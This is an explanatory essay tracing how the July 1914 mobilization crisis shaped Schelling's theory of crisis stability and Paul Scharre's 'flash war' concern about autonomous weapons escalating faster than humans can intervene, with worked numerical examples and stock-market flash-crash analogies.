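# Flash war, hyperwar and the lesson of 1914: how writers on military AI use the July crisis

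## The July crisis of 1914 and mobilization by rail

The July crisis was the five-week diplomatic crisis that led to the First World War. It began on 28 June 1914, when a Bosnian Serb nationalist shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and ended on 4 August, when Britain declared war on Germany. Germany and Austria-Hungary were close allies, and Italy was a less dependable third. France and Russia formed the opposing alliance. Britain had friendly understandings with both but no firm commitment to fight.

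Writers on military AI often cite the July crisis as a precedent. They fear that automated forces could escalate a crisis faster than leaders can control it. In 1914, several governments put millions of men on trains within days of one another and were at war before the trains had finished running. How good the precedent is depends on who ordered what on which day, and on what a mobilization order set in motion.

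### From Sarajevo to Britain's entry

Gavrilo Princip, aged nineteen, killed the archduke and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo, the capital of Bosnia, which Austria-Hungary had annexed in 1908. The conspirators had trained in neighbouring Serbia, and their weapons came from a Serbian state arsenal. The head of Serbian military intelligence was behind the plot, though his government had not sanctioned it. Officials in Vienna blamed Serbia at once, with little evidence. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, asked for mobilization against Serbia the next day. The foreign minister, Leopold von Berchtold, agreed that the moment was good but first wanted to know Germany's position.

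On 5 July, Kaiser Wilhelm II, the German emperor, told Austria-Hungary that it could count on Germany's full support, even if action against Serbia brought war with Russia, which saw itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples. Historians call this promise the "blank cheque". According to the historian Annika Mombauer's *July Crisis 1914*, an entry in the scholarly encyclopedia 1914-1918-Online, German leaders believed they could still win a war in 1914 but not a few years later, because Russia was enlarging its army and improving its railways. They also thought that if Russia backed down, its partnership with France and Britain might break.

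For more than two weeks after that, little happened in public. Austro-Hungarian ministers met on 7 July and agreed, with only the Hungarian prime minister dissenting, to make demands that Serbia would almost certainly refuse. They then waited, because many of their soldiers were away on harvest leave and the French president was about to pay a state visit to Russia. Vienna preferred to act once he was sailing home and could no longer confer with the tsar in person. To appear calm, Vienna and Berlin sent leading figures on holiday.

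The Serbian government received the ultimatum at six in the evening on 23 July and had forty-eight hours to reply. Serbia accepted nearly all of it, but Austria-Hungary broke off relations, declared war on 28 July and began shelling Belgrade, the Serbian capital. Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, proposed mediation more than once during these days. Germany gave him half-hearted support, and Austria-Hungary did not take up the offer.

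On 26 July Russia brought into force its "Period Preparatory to War", which Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, describes as a scheme for accelerating mobilization. German intelligence detected the measures. They fell short of general mobilization, and Russian leaders insisted that they did not make war unavoidable. On the afternoon of 30 July, Tsar Nicholas II agreed to mobilize the whole army, having approved the same order and withdrawn it the day before, as Sass (2014) recounts in *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*. Five days later all the great powers except Italy were at war.

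| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilization, to begin the next day |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary orders general mobilization; Germany announces an "imminent danger of war" |
| 1 August | France and Germany order mobilization; Germany declares war on Russia |
| 2 August | First day of German mobilization; German troops occupy Luxembourg |
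| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium; Britain declares war on Germany |

The German order is two sentences long. Wilhelm tells the army and navy to make ready "in accordance with the mobilization plans" and names 2 August as the first day of mobilization, in the text reproduced by German History in Documents and Images as *The Kaiser's Order for German Mobilization (August 1, 1914)*. On the day of the order, he briefly tried to send the army only against Russia. The British cabinet had been split over whether to fight, and the invasion of neutral Belgium gave Grey the reason he needed to enter the war.

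### How an army mobilized

The land powers of Europe kept only part of their armies in uniform in peacetime. Young men served as conscripts for a few years and then went home as reservists. Germany had a standing army of 856,000 and about four million reservists, according to the popular history magazine HistoryNet. Until the reservists arrived, most units were well below their planned fighting strength.

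Mobilization had two stages. First, reservists travelled to depots, collected uniforms and weapons, and joined their units. Trains then carried the completed units to assembly areas near the frontier, and the men marched the rest of the way. Military planners called only the first stage "mobilization" and the second "concentration", a distinction that Stevenson preserves. Most general accounts of 1914 use "mobilization" for both.

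The railways limited how fast armies could mobilize. *Railroads During Mobilization-4*, a page on a specialist website about the German army of 1914, gives the figures. A goods wagon held up to forty men or eight horses. Military trains ran at about 30 kilometres an hour, slow enough to leave some slack for breakdowns. A double-track line could take a train every twenty minutes, or every forty on a single-track line, which also had to carry returning trains.

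A German army corps, with its guns, horses and supply columns, filled about 140 trains, according to the companion page *Railroads During Mobilization-5*. Those trains had some 6,000 wagons, nearly half of them for horses. A corps usually received twenty trains a day, so it needed a week to arrive complete. Some units from Pomerania and Silesia, in the east of the country, spent up to four days on trains to reach the western border, and after that many troops still had to walk fifty kilometres or more.

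Nobody could work all this out in the middle of a crisis, so the German General Staff, the body that planned the army's wars, had a railway department that did it in advance. The department prepared a military timetable with civilian railway officials and revised it every year. In the autumn of 1913 it began calculating a faster timetable, based on trains running at 40 kilometres an hour, but this was not ready in time, and the army used the slower one when war began.

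The German schedule ran by numbered days, starting from 2 August:

- On the first two days, civilian trains still ran more or less as usual beside the military ones.
- Civilian traffic stopped on the third day. The movement of reservists to depots and units was at its height from then until the fifth.
- From the evening of the fifth day until the fourteenth, trains took the bulk of the army to its assembly areas.

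The timetable included 20,800 trains for the first stage alone, and *Railroads During Mobilization-5* puts their load at 2,070,000 men, 118,000 horses and 400,000 tons of material. HistoryNet gives different totals, 11,000 trains and more than three million passenger journeys by 18 August, which seem to belong to the second stage. Adding the two counts of men together would double-count any reservist who rode first to his depot and then to the frontier. For comparison, France needed 10,000 trains and Britain 1,000, according to figures that Ham takes from David Stevenson in *War by train timetable*.

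The planners did allow for things going wrong. German schedules for the main deployment left four hours free in every twenty-four, and the French ones included a twelve-hour break after the eleventh day so that late trains could catch up. German staff officers also practised improvising in war games in which someone declared a line destroyed or changed the deployment without warning. Austria-Hungary had a harder problem than Germany or France because it did not know whom it would be fighting. It had one deployment plan for a war against Serbia alone and another for a war in which Russia joined.

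Russia was the slowest of the great land powers to mobilize, but estimates of the gap differ. According to 1914-1918-Online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Russian Empire)* (2014), the Russian General Staff estimated in 1913 that Russia needed thirteen to fifteen days, Germany twelve, and Austria-Hungary sixteen, while Russian troops from the Caucasus and Central Asia would take forty. 1914-1918-Online's *Railways (Russian Empire)* (2014) says that mobilizing and concentrating the army took a month or more, at least twice as long as Russia's enemies needed. The shorter figure probably covers the forces that would open the campaign, and the longer one something closer to the whole army.

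### The German plan

Russia's slowness mattered most to Germany, because the German war plan depended on it. Germany expected to face France in the west and Russia in the east, and in December 1905 Alfred von Schlieffen, then chief of the General Staff, wrote a memorandum on how to avoid fighting both at once. *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (Stein, 2021) explains that nearly the whole army would first go west, march through Belgium and the Netherlands to get around the French border fortresses, and destroy the French army about forty days after mobilization began, before turning east. There was never a detailed plan for the eastern half of the war.

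Historians still argue about how fixed this design was. Terence Zuber argues that there never was a Schlieffen Plan, though much of the profession disagrees with him. Their debate has clarified how much Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke the Younger, altered the design. Moltke, chief of the General Staff in 1914, gave up the march through the Netherlands because he wanted a neutral neighbour through which a blockaded Germany could still trade. The advance then had to pass through a narrower corridor in Belgium, where the fortress of Liège stood in the way. In 1913 Moltke also cancelled the alternative plan for sending the main army east. From then on, Stein writes, Germany could not in effect fight Russia without fighting France first.

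Schlieffen's plan was increasingly out of date by 1914. He had written it when Russia was weak from defeat by Japan and revolution at home, and he assumed that Russian railways could bring up no more than 200 military trains a day. By 1914 the figure was 360. Stevenson reports that France and Russia had also agreed in December 1913 on a railway-building programme that would bring Russian divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster by 1917 or 1918.

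German mobilization led to fighting sooner than any other country's. In the other countries, mobilization produced an army that waited behind its own frontier for a further order. The German schedule included attacks on two neutral states in its first days. One division had to take Luxembourg before dawn on the first day, because the deployment needed that country's railway lines. Six infantry brigades had to seize Liège by the fourth day, or two of the German armies would have no way through. These brigades left for the border at peacetime strength, without waiting for their reservists, and were to complete their mobilization during the assault. The main deployment by rail did not begin until the evening after Liège was supposed to fall.

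France and Russia also had aggressive plans. France's Plan XVII led to a headlong offensive into Germany, and Russia intended to invade Germany and Austria-Hungary before all its troops had arrived. But neither country had to cross a border in the first hours to keep its trains running. During the crisis, France pulled its troops ten kilometres back from the frontier so that no chance clash would make it look like the aggressor. Germany could not have held its troops back for long and still carried out its plan.

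### The war-by-timetable account

Some writers have concluded from these facts that Europe's leaders slid into a general war they did not want. On this account, the mobilization plans were so intricate, and so dangerous to interrupt, that once one power had begun, the others had to follow. The best-known version comes from the British historian A. J. P. Taylor, who called the war "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables" (quoted in Derrick, 2011, *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*).

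## How 1914 became a lesson about haste: Tuchman, Schelling and Taylor

Taylor's book-length version of the railway argument, *War by Timetable*, came out in 1969. By then, Americans who worried about nuclear war had been drawing lessons from the July crisis for several years. The historian Barbara Tuchman had told the story to a very large audience, including President John F. Kennedy. The economist Thomas Schelling had used the crisis as the opening example in a theory of why some weapons make war more likely than others. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who warns about autonomous weapons, quotes Schelling.

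### Tuchman and the Cuban missile crisis

Tuchman's *The Guns of August* appeared in 1962 and stayed on the bestseller list for more than forty weeks. Most of it is about the first month of fighting, but the early chapters cover how the war began. A 2013 blog post about the book, Marginal Virtues' *The Guns of August*, quotes her as writing that "the pull of military schedules" dragged Germany, France and Britain into war. Tuchman was writing narrative history, and she left it to others to explain in general terms why military schedules have this effect.

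Kennedy read Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* a few months before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 22 October he told the public that the Soviet Union was putting missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop any more from arriving. On the evening of the 26th he talked about the First World War with his brother Robert and two aides, as the National Endowment for the Humanities recounts in *The Dramatist*. He said he would not follow a course that let anyone write "a comparable book about this time, The Missiles of October". The wording comes from Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir *Thirteen Days*, which dates the remark to "Saturday night, October 26", though the 26th was a Friday.

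Kennedy referred to Tuchman's lessons repeatedly, according to the Library of America, and The Past's *War Classics* reports that he pressed the book on colleagues and on the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan. It is harder to establish whether the book changed any of his decisions. People said afterwards that Tuchman had taught him to distrust military plans, and he did question his generals sharply that October, but he might have done so without having read her. The story still helped spread the lesson of 1914, because people could now compare a crisis that had ended in war with one that had not, and credit a history book with part of the difference.

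### Schelling on mobilization

Schelling developed most of his argument about haste while working on nuclear strategy, before he presented it as a lesson of 1914. In 1958 he wrote a paper for the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, about two adversaries who both want to avoid war but grow tempted to attack because each fears the other will attack first. Two years later, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, he asked for nuclear forces that would not "go off like a match in a fireworks factory" at the first alarm.

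Schelling wrote about 1914 in *Arms and Influence* (1966), in the chapter "The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm". For the history he relied on an article by the British historian Michael Howard and on Ludwig Reiners's *The Lamps Went Out in Europe*, whose chapters on mobilization he thought the best available. He did not cite Tuchman or Taylor for it.

Schelling began with railways and reserves. Mobilizing reserves by rail required planning on an enormous scale, down to the ratio of hay to horses, and the process was hard and dangerous to stop once it had begun. If a government halted its trains, reservists would report for duty with nowhere to go, men and horses would go hungry, and nobody could restart the movement at once. Schelling compared a halted mobilization to an aircraft running out of fuel over a fogged-in airfield. He thought a country that stopped halfway was in even more danger than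 one that was slow to mobilize.

In 1914, an army preparing to meet an attack looked to its neighbours like an army preparing to launch one, because both called up reservists and sent them to the frontier. The tsar wanted to mobilize against Austria-Hungary in time to help Serbia. A partial mobilization, in the south only, would not threaten Germany. But the plans for partial and full mobilization used the railways differently, and the army could not switch from the first to the second if Germany then attacked. Full mobilization would protect Russia against Germany, but to Germany it would look like preparation for total war. Schelling described the choice as one between trusting Germany and hedging against it, where the hedge might itself bring on the war.

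From this Schelling concluded that each side had reason to fear being slow. He quoted a British colonel, F. M. Maude, who had written in about 1900 that a statesman who saw war coming and hesitated to strike first was "guilty of crime against his country". Maude assumed that war was inevitable. Schelling instead supposed that war was only a serious possibility, that both sides were ready, that each might lose everything by hesitating, and that each knew the other was in the same position. Neither side would want war, but either might still decide that waiting was imprudent. A side that suspected the other of following Maude's advice would have an extra reason to follow it too.

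Schelling used the phrase "premium on haste" for the advantage, if war comes, of starting it or of striking back quickly if the other side does. He considered this premium the greatest source of danger that peace would turn into all-out war. He also thought the idea of inadvertent war, which results from steps taken by people who did not intend or expect them to lead to war, depended on it. A false alarm or a stray shot starts a major war only if somebody decides to act on it, and a leader who loses nothing by waiting another hour can use that time to find out whether the alarm is real.

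Schelling did not think a premium on haste was inevitable. He imagined the powers of 1914 as islands, each separated from its worst enemy by a hundred miles of rough water. An invader's troopships would have to cross open sea against the defender's submarines and shore guns. Being a few days late to mobilize would hardly matter, and a government in doubt could wait. His argument is therefore broader than the claim that railways caused the war. Technology mattered in combination with geography and plans, and later in the chapter he added warning systems, communications and beliefs about how to fight.

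The passage overstates how similar the continental armies were. All of them looked threatening to their neighbours when they mobilized, but only Germany's plan went straight from mobilization to invasion.

### From trains to bombers and missiles

In the late 1950s the United States relied mainly on bombers for retaliation and kept them on a few airfields. In 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik and announced that it had tested an intercontinental missile. American strategists began to fear that a surprise attack could destroy the bombers on the ground. Schelling observed that if one aircraft can destroy 45 parked on an airfield, catching the enemy's planes on the ground can be decisive, while having more planes than the enemy is only a modest advantage.

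One answer was to get the bombers into the air as soon as radar gave warning. Schelling thought this closely resembled the mobilizations of 1914. To avoid wasting fuel, the planes would fly towards their targets while leaders worked out whether the alarm was real. If it was false, they would turn back and land with empty tanks and tired crews. Some of the planes would need maintenance, and the force would no longer be synchronized. For a while it would be less ready and easier to destroy than if it had never taken off. Leaders who understood this might keep the planes on the ground when they ought to send them up. Or, once the planes were in a good position to attack, leaders might go ahead with a war they would otherwise have called off, because turning back would mean losing that position.

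The early missiles had a similar fault. They used refrigerated liquid fuel, took perhaps fifteen minutes or an hour to fill, and could not stand fuelled indefinitely. An order to fuel them therefore left a limited time to launch, after which the missiles would be less ready than before the order.

A force that could launch within fifteen minutes of a warning system's alarm might deter an enemy very well, but its commanders had to decide what to do when an alarm was uncertain. Launching might start a nuclear war by mistake, while waiting might leave them with nothing to launch if the alarm was real.

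Schelling found his nearest contemporary parallels to 1914 in Israel's reserve army and in civil defence, rather than in the missile force. Israel's army consisted mostly of reservists, and once they were called up the country could not keep them away from their jobs for long. If its neighbours prepared to attack, Israel would have to decide whether to mobilize and, if it did, whether to strike before the enemy's forces had assembled. A government that sent its people into shelters before a war would protect them but also strongly suggest to the enemy that it meant to attack. After two or three weeks underground the people would want to come out, and their leaders would be under pressure to settle the crisis one way or the other.

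Schelling did not think the American missile force of the mid-1960s resembled the armies of 1914. The United States by then had solid-fuelled Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and Polaris missiles on submarines, and neither had to be launched quickly to avoid being destroyed. He thought the problem was much closer to being solved than it had been in 1960, but warned that it would return if new weapons gave an advantage to whoever struck first. Missile defences might do this if they worked much better against an enemy whose missile force had already been disrupted by a surprise attack.

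### What Schelling recommended

Most of Schelling's remedies aim to make it safe to wait. The most important is second-strike capability, meaning nuclear forces that can survive an attack and retaliate. A country that wants 500 missiles left after an attack needs about 500 if they are on Polaris submarines. If its missiles are easy to destroy, it needs several times as many, and until it is attacked it could use all of them for a first strike. The vulnerable force is therefore more tempting to attack and more frightening to the enemy. Schelling wrote that each side can safely follow the rule "When in doubt, wait" if both have forces that can survive an attack.

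Schelling wanted what strategists call crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by attacking first out of fear that the other will. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, notes that historians disagree about whether Schelling, Bernard Brodie or Albert Wohlstetter had the idea first, and that strategists never agreed on a definition of the wider term "strategic stability".

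Schelling also looked for ways to prepare for war without appearing to prepare an attack. During the Cuban crisis, according to reports at the time, the Americans spread their bombers over more airfields, including those of large cities. This made the planes harder to destroy but no more useful in a surprise attack. If both sides take such steps, mobilizing can leave them safer than before.

Other precautions cost money or reduce efficiency. An air force can plan for its bombers to return in good order, which Schelling said the railway planners of 1914 had not done for their trains. It can also add locks, delays and double checks to its weapons. Schelling thought a country with many weapons would accept such precautions more readily than a country with few, because it would still have enough if some failed to fire. He therefore disagreed with people who wanted to prevent accidental war by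 cutting the number of weapons.

Leaders also had to understand their mobilization systems before they needed them. Howard had written of the "bland ignorance" of national leaders in 1914 about how their own systems worked. Schelling suspected that American presidents knew little more about theirs. He wrote that in 1914 only the people responsible for winning a war had thought about mobilization, and those responsible for deciding whether to fight one had not.

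Schelling acknowledged that a little danger can make people careful, as passengers sit stiller in a canoe than in a rowing boat. His theory of stability is in tension with his other work. Gavin describes a memo Schelling wrote on the Berlin crisis, which reached Kennedy in July 1961. In it, Schelling advised that if the United States used nuclear weapons at all, it should use them to raise the level of risk and bargain with that risk. Kennedy's national security adviser noted that the memo had made a "deep impression" on the president. Fifteen months later, Kennedy was telling his brother about *The Guns of August*.

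### Taylor's moral, and the objection from history

Taylor drew a different lesson. In his illustrated history of the war (1963), he wrote that "Nowhere was there conscious determination to provoke a war", a line quoted in the World Socialist Movement's *Book Review*. According to the publisher's summary, his later *War by Timetable* argued that the great powers' war plans, above all Germany's, were flawed because they all depended on railways, and that this would make war unavoidable once something set it off.

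Yet Taylor did not believe that the war as a whole was inevitable. Fox (1970), in *War By Timetable*, a review for a New Zealand student newspaper, quotes him as blaming the war on a lack of intelligence, courage and goodwill among Europe's leaders, who went to war "because they could not think of anything better to do". Blaming the leaders fits awkwardly with his remark about a war "imposed" by timetables.

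Taylor drew a lesson about deterrence for the nuclear age. "The deterrent failed to deter," he wrote of 1914 in *War by Time-Table*, adding that there was a contemporary moral for those who liked to find one. According to the military historian van Creveld in *Slithering into War*, Taylor expected almost to the end of his life that another such crisis would bring a third world war. Schelling took from 1914 the hope that better-designed forces would keep deterrence working, whereas Taylor expected deterrence to fail eventually, whatever their design. Van Creveld objects that nuclear weapons give leaders a reason to hold back that the leaders of 1914 lacked, since losing would not have meant the annihilation of most of their people.

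Later Cold War writers continued to make the comparison. An essay in The New York Review of Books likened the railway mobilizations to American and Soviet preparations for nuclear war, and described the main difference as how long the plans took to unfold. Steven Miller, introducing a collection of essays on 1914 from the journal *International Security*, wrote that the disaster "continues to haunt the contemporary security debate" (quoted by the bookseller Powell's). The political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1984) drew implications for American policy from the pre-war faith in attacking.

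Gavin, a historian of nuclear strategy, argues that this tradition began when Schelling and his colleagues relied on a distorted reading of the July crisis, which most historians now explain as the result of deliberate political choices. He finds the mistake understandable, since missiles had shortened military timetables and 1914 seemed the obvious case to study. But he sees little evidence that such military pressures have been a main cause of modern wars.

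If Gavin is right, Schelling loses his best historical example, but his reasoning is unaffected. He argues that if weapons reward whoever goes first, two sides that both prefer peace can still end up fighting. This conditional claim is a matter of logic, and a small calculation is enough to check it.

### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not Schelling's. Two countries are in a crisis, and each can wait or strike. The table shows one country's loss in each case, with peace counted as zero.

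| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **This side waits** | 0 | b |
| **This side strikes** | a | c |

A side loses *a* if it strikes first, *b* if it is struck first, and *c* if both strike at the same time, where *c* is between *a* and *b*. Both sides are better off if both wait than in any war. But a side that expects an attack does better to strike as well, because *c* is less than *b*.

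Let *p* be a leader's estimate of the chance that the other side will strike. Waiting then has an expected cost of *pb*. Striking has an expected cost of *pc* + (1 − *p*)*a*. Striking is the cheaper choice when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

The right-hand side is the threshold of fear at which a leader who wants peace will attack anyway. It depends on *a*, what a side loses by starting a war that might never have come, and on *b* − *c*, the loss it avoids by not being caught waiting.

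Suppose that *a* is 60, *b* is 100 and *c* is 80. The threshold is 60/80, or 75 per cent, so a leader who thinks an attack is 50 per cent likely will wait. Now suppose that going first brings a greater advantage, so that *a* is 20 and *c* is 60, with *b* still 100. The threshold falls to 20/60, or 33 per cent, and the same leader will strike. If both sides have very secure forces, *a* might be 95 and *c* 98. The threshold is about 98 per cent, which is close to Schelling's rule of waiting when in doubt.

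A low threshold on both sides adds to the danger because it gives each leader more reason to fear an attack. Each knows that the other will strike if the chance of being attacked seems to reach one in three.

The possible losses can also change during a crisis. Suppose that in the first case, where the threshold was 75 per cent, the bombers are in the air but must soon land to refuel. If being caught on the ground would raise *b* from 100 to 140, the threshold drops to 50 per cent. In both Schelling's bomber problem and his railway problem, the country similarly stands to lose more by waiting because of preparations it has already made.

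Time does not appear in the formula, so the threshold would not change if both sides' forces became ten times faster and the three costs stayed the same. Speed matters if it changes the costs. For instance, a quick enough attack could destroy the enemy's weapons before anyone can use them, which would lower *a*. The difference in *a* separates the 33 per cent case from the 75 per cent one.

They can also affect *p*, by leaving less time to check an alarm. Suppose a leader puts the chance of an attack at 5 per cent, and the warning system always detects a real attack but has a 10 per cent chance of sounding when there is none. When the alarm sounds, the leader's estimate should rise to about 34 per cent. If there is time for a second check that exposes nine false alarms in ten, the estimate will usually fall to zero when the alarm is false, and will rise to 84 per cent if the alarm survives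 the check. Without that time, the leader has to decide at 34 per cent, which is just enough to bring on a first strike if the threshold is 33 per cent but far too low if it is 75 per cent.

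## Flash war: Scharre's argument and its precedents

In the calculation above, a leader hears an alarm and decides whether to strike. Paul Scharre worries about fighting that leaves nobody time to decide. He served as a US Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, led the Pentagon team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, and now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. "Flash war" is his term for fighting that automated systems start or escalate faster than people can intervene. He modelled it on stock market flash crashes.

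Scharre uses "autonomous weapon" to mean one that chooses and attacks targets on its own. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) distinguishes three degrees of human control. A semi-autonomous weapon waits for a person's approval before each attack. A supervised weapon carries on unless its operator halts it. With a fully autonomous weapon, the operator cannot intervene in time. The harm a malfunction can do depends on what the weapon can destroy and how long it runs before somebody corrects it. The flash-war argument is mainly about this delay and what two opposing sets of weapons might do to each other during it.

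### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Scharre describes the crash in *Army of None* (2018). At 2:32 in the afternoon, Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas, began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 index of American shares. They were worth about $4.1 billion. The company used a program that split the sale into many small orders, a normal precaution against pushing down the price. It set the program to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time.

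High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded 27,000 contracts. The reselling raised trading volume, which made Waddell & Reed's program sell faster. It finished the sale in twenty minutes, though one of that size normally took hours. The price of E-minis fell 3 per cent in four minutes and pushed share prices down too. By 2:45 the Dow Jones index had lost nearly a tenth of its value.

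At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Prices then recovered almost as fast as they had fallen. In the meantime, more than 20,000 trades had gone through at absurd prices, some as low as a penny and some as high as $100,000. The exchanges and an industry regulator cancelled those that were clearly mistakes.

People still disagree about the cause. The official report of 2010 blamed the selling program for setting off the fall. In 2015 US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the market that day by placing large orders and cancelling them before they were filled, and he later pleaded guilty. Scharre thinks blaming Sarao is too simple, since his program was reportedly off during the steepest part of the fall. He believes several causes combined, and he calls the crash a "normal accident",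 the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a rare but inevitable failure in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly.

American exchanges had used circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices fall too far, since the crash of 1987. The market as a whole now pauses if the S&P 500 drops 7 or 13 per cent below the previous day's close, and shuts for the day at 20 per cent. In 2012 regulators added breakers for individual shares. If a share's price stays outside a band around its recent average for more than fifteen seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. Flash crashes still happen, but they usually stay small. Scharre reports that a few of the single-share breakers trip on an ordinary day, and that more than 1,000 tripped on one day in August 2015.

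### From trading to fighting

Scharre's essay for Foreign Policy, *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), warns that battlefields have no such safeguards and that a flash war would be far worse than a flash crash. Taken together, his writings give an argument with four premises:

1. Militaries gain by reacting faster than their rivals, so each automates more in order to keep up.
2. Rivals' automated systems will interact in ways that neither side predicted.
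3. Errors will multiply before people can understand them and step in.
4. In war, nobody has the authority to make both sides stop.

If all four are true, a small clash could grow into a war, or a small war into a large one, without any government choosing it.

Scharre calls the competition to react faster an "arms race in speed", though he rejects most talk of an AI arms race. Scharre (2021) points out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that scholars reserve the term for abnormally fast growth in military spending, more than 10 per cent a year on one definition. The Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research in 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. Scharre's arms race in speed is closer to the biological kind, in which predators and prey both evolve to run faster and neither ends up better off. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States should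 respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" and the machines decided faster, "even if they're bad". A military that thinks its enemy has handed decisions to machines may feel it has to do the same, even if it trusts its own officers more.

Rivals keep their software secret from each other because an enemy who can predict a system can also trick it. This makes interactions between their systems hard to predict. But even very simple programs can produce a result that neither owner wanted. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes two booksellers on Amazon whose programs set the price of a biology book. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times its competitor's, to be slightly cheaper. The other then set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's, probably because its owner did not have the book and would need to buy a copy to fill an order. Each rule makes some commercial sense,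 but together they multiplied the price by 1.268 a day, and it reached $23,698,655.93 before anyone noticed. Starting from $134.97, where the price later settled, the two programs would have needed about 51 days to reach that peak.

The booksellers' prices got out of control because nobody was watching their slow programs, but fast programs can get out of control even while people are watching. In 2012, new software at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, failed to register when its orders had gone through, and so placed them again, more than a thousand times a second. The firm's engineers saw at once that something was wrong, but they had not built an off switch and took 45 minutes to stop it. The firm lost $460 million, more than it owned.

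Weapons could repeat errors in the same way. If one soldier mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy, the next may not, but every copy of a faulty program will make the same mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Scharre notes that people were in the loop both times and did not prevent the errors. They were able to stop the batteries afterwards, however, and he argues that an unsupervised Patriot could have shot down many more aircraft.

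### What speed adds

A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of the rules that people give their weapons. The model and its numbers are illustrative, not Scharre's. Suppose each side's weapons answer any attack with one *g* times as strong. After *n* replies, the latest attack is *g*ⁿ times as strong as the first. If each reply takes a time *t*, and people need a time *T* to step in, the fighting will have grown by a factor of

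*g*^(*T*/*t*)

before anyone can stop it.

If *g* is 1.2, each reply is 20 per cent stronger than the attack before it. Suppose people need ten minutes to intervene. If each reply takes five minutes, two replies happen in that time and the fighting grows by a factor of 1.44. If each takes ten seconds, sixty happen and the factor is more than 56,000, though in practice both sides would run out of weapons long before that. If *g* is 0.8, the exchange dies out at either speed, and faster weapons only end it sooner.

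The tendency to escalate therefore comes from the rules people write in advance, not from speed, though speed makes it much more dangerous. Some of Scharre's proposals would keep *g* low. In *Army of None* he suggests that robotic vehicles should hold their fire unless fired upon, and that their response should be limited and proportionate.

Physics limits how short *t* can be. Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scharre that automated trading was a "great analogy" for the problems of military automation. But he was not worried about a flash war, because even a hypersonic weapon needs twenty minutes to travel 700 miles. If each reply takes twenty minutes and *g* is still 1.2, the fighting grows by a factor of only 1.7 in an hour. Tousley made an exception for electronic warfare and cyberspace, where attacks can take milliseconds.

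Scharre now largely agrees. In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he says that an exchange of missiles might take several hours and a ground invasion at least several days, regardless of AI. He expects people to lose control much sooner in cyberspace. His argument also applies where opposing forces are already close together and flight times are short. Heather Roff, a researcher on the ethics of new weapons, gave him the example of autonomous patrols on the border between India and Pakistan. She worried less about a single drone than about a network in which one machine's permission to defend itself is linked to the responses of many others.

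### Stopping without a referee

The Chicago exchange stopped every E-mini trader at the same moment, so stopping put no trader at a disadvantage. Afterwards the authorities undid the worst trades. Neither remedy is available in war. "There is no arbiter to call 'time out'", Scharre writes, and nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. The loss may give the ship's government a new reason to fight.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre proposes "human circuit breakers", which would limit how much an automated system can do before a person has to approve anything further. A military could build these into its own weapons without waiting for a treaty, but it would then be pausing alone. If the enemy's weapons kept firing, it may lose its forces before deciding whether to use them. Schelling's halted trains had the same problem. A military can pause safely only if its forces can survive the pause,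 so human circuit breakers would help most in small clashes and least in a major war between forces that are easy to destroy.

For peacetime, Scharre suggests an agreement on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near one another. His model is the Incidents at Sea agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union made during the Cold War to keep encounters between their forces from escalating. He does not expect such rules to last once a war has begun.

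### Would commanders use weapons they cannot control?

Military officers have strong reasons to refuse a weapon that might escape their control, and Scharre himself supplies some of the evidence that they would. For *Army of None* he interviewed Captain Galluch of the US Navy about Aegis, a ship-defence system that can fire automatically while its crew supervises. Scharre asked what Galluch would think of switching on the automatic mode and sending everyone ashore. It was the only question in four hours that Galluch could not answer immediately, because the idea had never occurred to him. Chinese officers have also told Scharre that they distrust AI and want people supervising it.

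*AI and Autonomy in War*, a report from the American research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about autonomous weapons often don't account for how militaries use them in practice, as part of a larger process for applying force. It rates the risk from the feared problems as low. But it measures risk by outcomes such as civilian deaths and friendly fire. A weapon could do well on both measures and still escalate a crisis by sinking an enemy warship that the government using the weapon would have preferred to leave alone.

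Scharre accepts that militaries want reliable weapons and control over their own forces, but replies that they sometimes want other things more. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* notes that accidents unconnected with war killed more than 5,000 American service members between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the forces. Scharre also describes the development of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Its developers, under pressure to meet deadlines, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

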